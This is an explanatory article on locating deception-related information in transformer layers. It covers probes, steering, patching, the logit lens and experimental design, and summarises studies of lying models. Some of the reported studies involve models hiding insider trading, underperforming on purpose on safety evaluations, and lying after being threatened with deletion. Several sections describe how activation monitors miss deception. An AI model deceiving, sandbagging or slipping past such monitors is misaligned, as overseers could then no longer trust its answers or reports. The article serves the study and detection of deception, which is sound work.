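# Locating deception and task information in transformer layers and components

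## What it means to locate information in a transformer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a false answer when they could have given the true one. They may do this because they were told to in the prompt, or only because the situation rewards it. Almost all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, the numbers that hold the intermediate results. Researchers can often tell from the activations that a model is lying, and can often alter them so that it stops. They have had much less success identifying which parts of the network are responsible. A localization is a claim that particular layers, parts or patterns of activation carry or produce a behaviour.

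*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studies one of the simplest cases of deception, using the prompt "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The true answer is Canberra, and a likely lie is Sydney. The main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Most localization work uses open-weight models because the methods need access to the activations. In this example, the answer is one word, the truth is undisputed, and the prompt explicitly asks for a lie. Even so, the question "where is the deception?" has no single answer until we define what counts as the deception and what it means to locate it.

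### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each token position keeps its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

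Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). These are the network's components, the parts that have their own weights. In Huan and colleagues' notation, layer $l$ changes the stream at position $i$ as follows:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the vector after the previous layer. It passes through unchanged, so whatever a component added in layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 25 unless something in between cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by reading part of the stream and adding its negative.

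The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and only attention moves information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there to the stream. One pair of weight matrices determines which positions the head draws on, and another pair determines what it copies from them. In the Australia example, a head at the last position before the answer might draw mostly on "Australia" or mostly on "lie". The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study each head on its own.

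The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP block, which passes the vector through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The block processes each position separately, after the attention heads have added their outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates attention heads mainly with routing information, and MLP blocks often with transforming it and recalling facts. On this account, MLP blocks would typically do the work of getting from "capital" and "Australia" to Canberra, though this division of labour is only a tendency.

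After the last layer, $L$, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities for the next token follow from those scores. Applying the update repeatedly from the bottom gives

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector. (Both equations leave out normalization steps that rescale the vector.) Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its sum has 1,057 terms: 1,024 heads, 32 MLP blocks and the starting vector. The margin by which Sydney beats Canberra therefore splits, rescaling aside, into 1,057 contributions, and much of the hope for localization rests on that. The catch is that the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 20 computes its output from what earlier components have written, so a large contribution may only pass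 on work that happened elsewhere.

### Four meanings of "where"

Suppose that a head in layer 9 copies a trace of the word "lie" to the last position of the prompt (the layer numbers here are invented). No component erases the trace, and in layer 20 an MLP block responds to it by adding a vector that favours Sydney.

The instruction to lie can be located in several ways. The head in layer 9 writes it at the last position, where a researcher can read it at any layer from 9 to the top of the network. The MLP block in layer 20 uses it. Intervening on either component can change the answer, but so can intervening at a place that had no part in the lie, for instance by adding a strong push towards Canberra in layer 25.

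Claims that information is readable, written or used at a location need different evidence. Readability is the easiest to establish but reveals the least about mechanism, because activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later component uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. A claim that a component writes information has to give a token position as well as a layer. For example, the head in layer 9 writes the trace at the last position, but the trace was already present at the position of the word "lie" before any component ran. A claim that a component uses information is causal, since it means the component would have acted differently without that information.

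An intervention that works at a component doesn't establish that the component uses the information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimized edits at randomly chosen heads often made a model as truthful as edits at heads selected for carrying information about truth did. They argue that researchers need to state precisely what a localization is for.

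### What a lying model may represent

Locating information also requires specifying which information to look for. While the model composes its lie about Australia's capital, its activations may carry the true answer (Canberra), the false answer (Sydney), the instruction to deceive, a decision to follow that instruction, and the task itself (the topic is geography, the answer should be a capital, and answering requires recalling a fact).

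A model can represent some of these without the rest. One that never learned the capital can still represent the instruction, and one that represents both can still answer Canberra when told to lie. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied such failures to lie. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements under prompts that asked for honesty or for lies, and compared activations along several directions. Each direction was the average activation in one group of runs minus the average in another. When the model told the truth despite a prompt to lie, its activations resembled those of successful lies along the honest-versus-lying direction, but resembled those of honest runs along the direction that separates successful from failed lies. The model apparently encodes what the prompt asked for separately from whether it complies. A classifier using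 these two directions and a true-versus-false one, across layers, sorted runs into honest answers, lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with unfamiliar wording, so some of the signal probably came from the wording.

A model can also deceive without being instructed to. In instructed deception, the prompt asks for a falsehood, while spontaneous deception happens when the situation rewards a falsehood that nobody asked for. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) uses a case somewhere in between, in which the system prompt threatened the model with deletion for telling the truth and promised continued operation for lying. A purely spontaneous case may contain no word like "lie" for a detector to pick up.

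The decision is the hardest item to locate, and there may not always be one. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for it in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used games and sales scenarios that rewarded deception without requesting it. They cut the reasoning off after selected sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each cut, and counted how many ended in deception. They treated a rise of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next as a commitment. The first such rise came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model, but only 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces contained one. A one-word answer about Australia has no written reasoning to cut, so any decision has to happen inside the layers.

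The task is easy to overlook because it is present in both honest and deceptive runs. Yang and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements starts out the same under honest and deceptive instructions, but in lying runs it rotates across the layers until it points nearly the opposite way. They found the same rotation when the model had to report left and right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no deception. Both tasks require converting a known answer into a different one, so the rotation may come from that conversion rather than from lying.

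Deception-related information is whatever in the activations distinguishes a deceptive response to a task from an honest response to the same task. Task-semantic information is the information in the activations about the subject, the question and the operation the task requires.

### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether the prompt asked for a lie. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from those activations, but not whether the model uses it.

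Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream or to head outputs while the model runs, changing $h$ to $h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If steering away from the lying direction changes the model's answer from Sydney to Canberra, the researcher has found a place where an intervention affects the output.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value. In an example from *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), if zeroing a neuron leaves a model unable to recall a country's capital, the neuron played some role in the recall. However, both kinds of replacement can put the network in a state it never normally enters.

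Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run and measures the change in output. For example, a researcher might prompt a model to lie about the capital of Australia, then insert one head's output from that run into a run with an honest prompt. If the answer shifts towards Sydney, the head's output carried information that the rest of the network uses.

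### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix normally operates only on the vector that leaves the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier. It takes the stream after layer $l$, normalizes it as the model would at the end, and computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This can work because each layer only adds to the stream, so a mid-network vector is often in something close to the format that the unembedding matrix expects.

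Huan and colleagues applied the lens to the Australia prompt and saw the candidate lies "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appear in the middle and late layers before the answer began, at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. The lens alone cannot show that the model went on to use them. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. This second limit is important for deception because the lens suits words the model might say next, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", but an instruction or a decision has no obvious next word.

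*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that logit lens readouts favour certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers, and that the method fails entirely on some model families, including BLOOM and OPT. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). That paper introduced the tuned lens, which corrects the readouts with a learned translation from each layer's format into the final layer's. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, and it tends to skip the intermediate steps that would most interest a researcher studying lies.

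A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation at a given layer affects the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens's readouts included "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code. This comes closer to reading an intention than predicting the next token does, but the lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

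### Why the location matters

A monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations as it runs, and its builder has to choose where it reads and what kind of information it detects. A monitor that detects the instruction to lie would flag the Australia prompt even if the model correctly answered Canberra, and might miss a lie that nobody requested. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap. In scenarios where a role such as salesperson rewarded lying but nobody instructed the model to lie, their classifier scored 68% when trained on instructed lies, while one trained on those scenarios scored 82%.

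Where information is located also affects how narrow an intervention can be. If lying depended on a few components, a developer could disable those and leave the rest of the network alone. Huan and colleagues reduced lying to the level of ordinary error by zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads. The usefulness of this approach depends on what else the heads do, since a head that carries "Australia" forward is also needed for the honest answer. Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

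Locating information can also help test claims about a model's honesty. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, the wrong answer alone does not show whether it lied or did not know. Evidence that it represented Canberra while answering would help settle the question. A developer who says that training has removed deception is claiming that it changed what produces the false answers. If a probe no longer detects deception after training, that supports the claim only weakly, because training may have changed the signal the probe reads while leaving the components that produce the false answers intact.

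## Building a comparison that isolates deception

Researchers look for deception-related information by comparing a model's activations in two conditions, one deceptive and one honest. Subtracting the average activation in one condition from the average in the other gives a difference-of-means direction, which captures everything that differs on average between the conditions. A probe trained on the same runs can also use any of those differences.

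Suppose the prompt about Australia's capital begins with "Tell a lie" in one condition and "Tell the truth" in the other. If the activations at some layer differ, the difference may reflect a decision to deceive, or just the word "lie" or the answer the model is about to give. If the honest prompts asked about other countries, it could also reflect the topic. Steering and patching don't separate these possibilities, because they insert the same difference into the model.

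### Opposite instructions, identical replies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt, which precedes the conversation, to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. They wrote the reply themselves, using the same statement of fact under both instructions, and trained a probe on the residual stream at all but the last five of the reply's tokens. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain the omission with a reply that begins "The blue whale is the". At that point the reply is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on what the model carries over from the instruction.

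Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings, such as when the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, they reported catching 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found a discrepancy in the code that set this threshold and caught 73.2% after correcting it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also noted that the probe sometimes fired on the topic of deception.

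A weakness of this design is that the instruction predicts the label perfectly. Every token of the reply comes after the instruction, so attention heads can copy traces of it forward. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using personas who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Their replication of the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when false answers came with a persona prompt and true answers with the ordinary assistant prompt, but only 0.438 when both came with the same persona prompt.

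A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones. One likely reason is that a true answer disobeys the persona prompt, and the probe had learned to associate disobedience with dishonesty. The probe scored 0.170 in a separate test where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction (such as using square brackets) and the right answer broke it.

von Klinski and colleagues repaired this by adding questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer as replies and labelled each by whether it was correct, so that truth no longer went together with obedience or with the more probable reply. Their probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with a shared one. What this comparison isolates, however, is whether a reply contradicts what the model normally says is true. It does not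 distinguish a lie from a wrong answer given for another reason.

### How much the instruction pair matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the replies, the tokens the probes read and the layer. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
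|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The small share for the layer is weak evidence about where deception-related information is, because the analysis covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, which lie between about half and three quarters of the way up. The large share for the instruction pair is more of a problem for localization, because it means that two researchers who word their prompts differently may be looking for different things.

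Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive, but their result could also come from a probe that detects the wording of the instruction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran a control in which the inserted replies gave no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, based on a 1991 taxonomy. Across ten test sets, the default pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best taxonomy pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they picked the pairs after seeing the results. They also generated scenarios for one known type of deception at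 a time. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8.

The taxonomy shows that "deception" is too broad a label for a single comparison, though there are probably fewer than 16 distinct signals. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at 0.84 or higher, while scores from the probe for counterfeits (made-up sources or evidence) correlated less with the rest. A layer or head found with one type of pair may therefore not matter for another.

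### Crossing the prompt with the statement

A two-by-two design can separate factors that a single pair of conditions mixes together. Yang and colleagues combined an honest or lying prompt with a true or false statement, and asked the model whether the statement was true. To see how this helps, suppose that an activation has only three numbers. The first depends on whether the statement is true, the second on the prompt, and the third on the answer the model is about to give. (All the values are invented.)

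| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | (3, 1, 2), answers "True" | (1, 1, 0), answers "False" |
| Lying prompt | (3, 5, 0), answers "False" | (1, 5, 2), answers "True" |

Subtracting the average of the right column from the average of the left gives the truth of the statement:

$$(3, 3, 1) - (1, 3, 1) = (2, 0, 0)$$

Subtracting the average of the top row from the average of the bottom row gives the lying condition:

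$$(2, 5, 1) - (2, 1, 1) = (0, 4, 0)$$

With only the true statements, lying minus honest would be $(3, 5, 0) - (3, 1, 2) = (0, 4, -2)$, which mixes the lying condition with the change in answer. With only the runs that answer "True", it would be $(1, 5, 2) - (3, 1, 2) = (-2, 4, 0)$, which also mixes two things, the lying condition and the change from a true statement to a false one.

Real activations have thousands of entries, and the factors' effects don't always add this neatly. Because the truth direction rotates between honest and lying runs, Yang and colleagues computed it separately for each prompt condition instead of averaging over both.

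A lying prompt differs from an honest one in its wording and also asks the model to reverse the answer, so comparing the two does not isolate deception. Yang and colleagues used 156 lying prompts, which makes the result less likely to depend on a particular word. But they used only one honest prompt, so any feature of it could still contribute to the difference.

### Role-play with an incentive

An incentive can replace the instruction to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a second training set from short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In the replication by von Klinski and colleagues, a probe trained on these scenarios scored 0.941 with separate prompts and 0.819 with a shared persona prompt, so it depended less on the prompt than the instruction-pair probe did.

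The scenarios can still reveal the label. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an AI legal assistant earns a high reward if the client buys an expensive service, although a cheaper one would suit the client better. The honest version adds that the assistant puts good advice ahead of reward, and the deceptive version reminds it to aim for reward. Neither contains the word "lie", but each indicates what the assistant should do. A researcher could instead give every run the same incentive and sort the replies by whether the model deceived. The prompt would then not determine the label, but the model may lie more readily in some scenarios than in others, so the honest and deceptive replies could again differ in topic.

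*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the persona described in the system prompt, and compares the probe's score token by token. Differences in score then cannot come from the words at those tokens, but they can come from the persona. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's false beliefs, in which case it isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues define a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This makes the labels clear, but it counts a reply as a lie even when the model has sincerely adopted the role's beliefs.

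### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

Fine-tuning can make a model give false answers without a prompt that asks for them. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the original model. In four of the five models, a probe separated the two versions perfectly by layer 1, 2 or 3.

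An honesty probe's success in early layers doesn't necessarily mean that dishonesty is located there, because fine-tuning evidently leaves a fingerprint whatever the data contain. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could distinguish the adapters in each pair with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. The fingerprint and honesty directions were nearly unrelated, so the fingerprint probably doesn't account for the whole honesty signal, but removing it still raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error, by 4% to 23%.

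Other results also suggest that the probe detected something narrower than dishonesty. Before fine-tuning, the models already separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.838, so the examples themselves differed. The direction learned from the original questions scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones, although the adapters in that test may have had different settings.

Such a model may not be lying at all. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models still know the right answers. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

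To address this, they trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Having the belief in writing makes the label much more reliable, but the method covers only lies that the model's reasoning reveals.

### Environments that fix the label

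In some designs, the situation determines which answer is a lie. In a game by Jayabahu, the system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a speaker claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the value.

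The game exposes a trap in training a probe only on honest runs. With an ally, the true value and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so nothing in the data tells the probe which one to track. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. On those lies, its AUROC for the true value was 0.006 at the final layer. This looks as if the model had hidden the truth or lost it, but a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000. (It also had about twice as many examples, so the separation of the two labels may not explain the entire gain.)

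Since the prompt states the value, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version of the task, the model had to infer the value by comparing two queue lengths. For an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. For the reward-trained version, where the prompt stated the value, the probe read it perfectly by layer 4. The layer at which "the truth" becomes readable therefore depends heavily on whether the model has to infer it.

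*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to 163,016 transcripts, in which earlier text establishes the facts. In many of them, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". Both replies occur after both kinds of answer, so a probe has to relate the reply to what came before. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

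However, nearly all the models they probed had written none of the text in the dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' inserted replies have the same drawback. A component that detects a contradiction in someone else's text may not be one that produces lies.

### Choosing the token position

A comparison also needs a position where the activations are read. The end of the prompt suits one-word answers, because the model predicts the answer there and no answer text exists yet that could differ between conditions. But the late layers at this position are computing the next token, which is why Jayabahu randomized the letters. In a long reply, the model may also start to deceive well after this point.

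Chat-template tokens are the formatting markers that separate the turns of a conversation. They are the same in every run, so any difference in their activations must come from the surrounding context. Von Klinski and colleagues read activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, when the whole reply is available. Huan and colleagues saw candidate lies at the markers before the reply, while the model is still preparing it. Llama uses more tokens than Gemma to open the model's turn, so counting three tokens back from the end of the prompt reaches a different kind of token in each. For comparisons across models, Jayabahu recommends matching positions by their role in the template.

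Response tokens provide many readings per reply and are the natural choice for studying longer deception. If the model wrote the replies itself, the honest and deceptive texts will differ, and the probe can separate them by their wording instead of by deception. Using identical replies in both conditions avoids this problem, but the model may never have produced that text itself.

The choice of tokens made little difference in Natarajan and colleagues' analysis, but all the tokens they tried came after the instruction, so a probe that detects the instruction could have succeeded at any of them. Token position matters more for localization, because an attention head may write information at one token and not at the next.

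### Checks before examining the layers

Before reading any layer, a researcher should confirm that the model can answer the question correctly. Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. In the Liars' Bench dataset, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply to an instruction to deceive counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets the statement right. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question could be luck. Yang and colleagues required at least eight correct answers out of ten to separate known facts from hallucinations.

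The model must also have followed the instruction. Yang and colleagues excluded runs where it didn't from their main analyses and studied the failed lies separately. An overall deception rate can mislead. Two of Jayabahu's models gave rivals false answers about half the time because they gave every rival the same answer, regardless of the flag. Calculating the rate separately for each true value distinguishes this from partial deception.

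Finally, a classifier given only the words should fail to separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones. The usual baseline is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to rarer words. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports TF-IDF AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets, so much of what an activation probe detects there could be vocabulary. By contrast, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier did significantly worse than the activation probe.

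For instruction pairs with identical replies, this baseline is not very informative, because it must score 0.5 on the replies alone and can easily score 1.0 if it sees the instructions. A more informative test is to train the activation probe on some wordings of the instruction and evaluate it on others. Simple text baselines can also miss problems. In Zolfaghari's data, reply length predicted the label no better than chance, and variety of vocabulary reached only 0.58 to 0.59. Only the tests with unrelated adapters and reworded questions showed how little the probe's near-perfect score had established about dishonesty.

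## Reading which layers carry deception information

A researcher can train a separate probe on each layer to distinguish deceptive runs from honest ones, then plot detection performance against depth. High performance at a layer shows only that the deception information is readable there.

### One probe per layer

The researcher runs the model on every example and saves the residual stream after each layer, always at the same token position or averaged over the same tokens. A model with 32 layers gives 32 datasets with identical labels. At layer $l$, a logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that an activation $x_l$ comes from a deceptive run:

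$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid x_l) = \sigma(w_l^\top x_l + b_l)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training chooses the weights $w_l$ and the offset $b_l$ to fit the labels. A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. Its direction is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one,

$$\theta_l = \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}$$

and the score of a new activation is $\theta_l^\top x_l$.

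The difference-of-means probe and logistic regression can weight the same entries of the vector differently. Suppose deceptive and honest runs differ by 4 on average in one entry, where individual runs vary widely, and by 1 in another, where they barely vary. The difference-of-means probe gives the first entry four times the weight of the second. Logistic regression can give more weight to the second, which separates the runs more cleanly. This flexibility often makes logistic regression the better detector, but it also means the probe can fit accidental patterns in the training data.

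Cross-validation tests each probe on examples it has not seen. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested. The honest and deceptive versions of a fact stay in the same part, so the test facts are new to the probe. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, held out whole topics, which also stops a probe from memorizing a topic's vocabulary.

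The researcher then plots AUROC against layer number. Activations tend to grow with depth, which makes raw scores from different layers hard to compare. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

The last step is to test the probe on a different kind of data, and changing the topic may not be enough. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about another, such as science. At 70% of the model's depth, the AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subjects. For probes trained on geography and tested on science, it was at least 0.965 at every layer. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. The high scores in the first layers make this more likely, since a model presumably needs several layers to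 combine a fact with an instruction to lie about it.

### Where the curves peak

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a logistic probe on the last token to tell the two apart. They tested four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models. The probe's accuracy started near chance, at about 50%, in the earliest layers, consistently peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly.

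Peak accuracy rose with model size, from below 70% in the smallest models to about 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and 90% in the larger DeepSeek model. Some of this trend may come from the arguments themselves, because small models were worse at following the instruction. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest.

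*Rift* and Boxo et al. both probed a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One found nearly perfect detection at every layer, and the other found detection little better than chance at any layer. The network is about the same, so the difference must come mostly from the prompts and replies each study compared. A layer profile therefore depends on those prompts and replies as well as on the model.

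Long and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements as "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. Their probes used the last token before the model's reply to predict which answer the instruction called for. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three instructions. These probes do not detect deception, because the data for each probe included only one kind of instruction.

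Long and colleagues compared the instructions using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The dictionaries had about 128,000 features per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma. For each instruction, the researchers averaged the features' activity at every layer, then measured how far apart the averages were, how similar their directions were, and what share of the active features they had in common.

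In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages moved apart sharply between layers 10 and 16, and the gap was largest at layer 16. In Gemma, the gap was largest at layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so changing the system prompt's wording does not by itself cause a large shift. The pattern also held for a set of messy, varied claims, even though a two-dimensional plot of their activations showed no separation between true and false.

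Some individual features changed almost completely between the two instructions. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 responded strongly under the deceptive instruction but not the truthful one. This is not enough to show that they are deception features, because the deceptive prompt also contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" and changes the answer the model has to give. In addition, Long and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Llama model using dictionaries built for the base model, so individual features may fit the tuned model less well.

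| Work | Model | What the measurement separates | Where it is strongest | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek | Arguments for right and wrong answers | Varies with the model | About 67% |
| Long and colleagues, probes | Llama-3.1-8B | Instructed answers "True" and "False" | Layer 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Long and colleagues, features | Llama-3.1-8B | Truthful and deceptive instructions | Layer 16 of 32 | 50% |
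| Long and colleagues, both | Gemma-2-9B | As for Llama | Layer 21 of 42 | 50% |
| *Probing and Steering* | Llama-3.1-8B | Honest and deceptive instructions | Layers 11 to 20 of 32 | 34% to 63% |

Probe accuracy can also peak in the middle layers for properties other than deception. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell pairs of emotions apart in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy generally rose towards the middle layers and dipped slightly at the end, with a peak at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma. Many abstract properties may simply be easiest to read from the middle layers.

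### The truth direction reverses when the model lies

A probe's score can also hide a change in what its direction means. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (Wannan Yang and György Buzsáki, 2024) provided the first evidence for such a change. It describes three stages of instructed lying in 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families.

*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a blog post on the same three stages, locates them in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers. Honest and lying runs separated at around layers 8 to 9, regardless of the statement. True and false statements separated at around layers 13 to 14. In the lying runs, the direction from true to false statements rotated between about layer 13 and layer 19 until it pointed opposite to the direction in the honest runs. A small model, Qwen-1.8b-chat, went through the first two stages but not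 the third, and it never lied when told to. The onset of the first two stages is only approximate, because the post measures them with distances that also increase when the activations themselves grow. For the first stage, it uses the distance between the honest and lying activations for the same statement, averaged over all statements. For the second, it uses the distance between the average activations for true and false statements.

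Yang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Wannan Yang, studied the third stage more closely in 2026. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They did this once for the honest runs, giving $d_H$, and once for the lying runs, giving $d_L$. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\cos(d_H, d_L) = \frac{d_H \cdot d_L}{\lVert d_H \rVert \, \lVert d_L \rVert}$$

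A similarity of 1 means that the directions are parallel, 0 that they are orthogonal, and −1 that they are opposite. In the earliest layers, true and false statements were mixed. Once the statements separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. From around layer 9 the similarity began to fall, and the directions became orthogonal and then, in the later layers, nearly opposite. In individual runs, the paths of an honest answer, a lie and a failed lie about the same statement started close together and also diverged from around layer 9.

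Throughout this rotation, a probe can remain accurate at every layer. To see why, suppose that an activation has only two numbers, with these averages (the values are invented):

| Layer | Honest, true | Honest, false | Lying, true | Lying, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Middle | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Late | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

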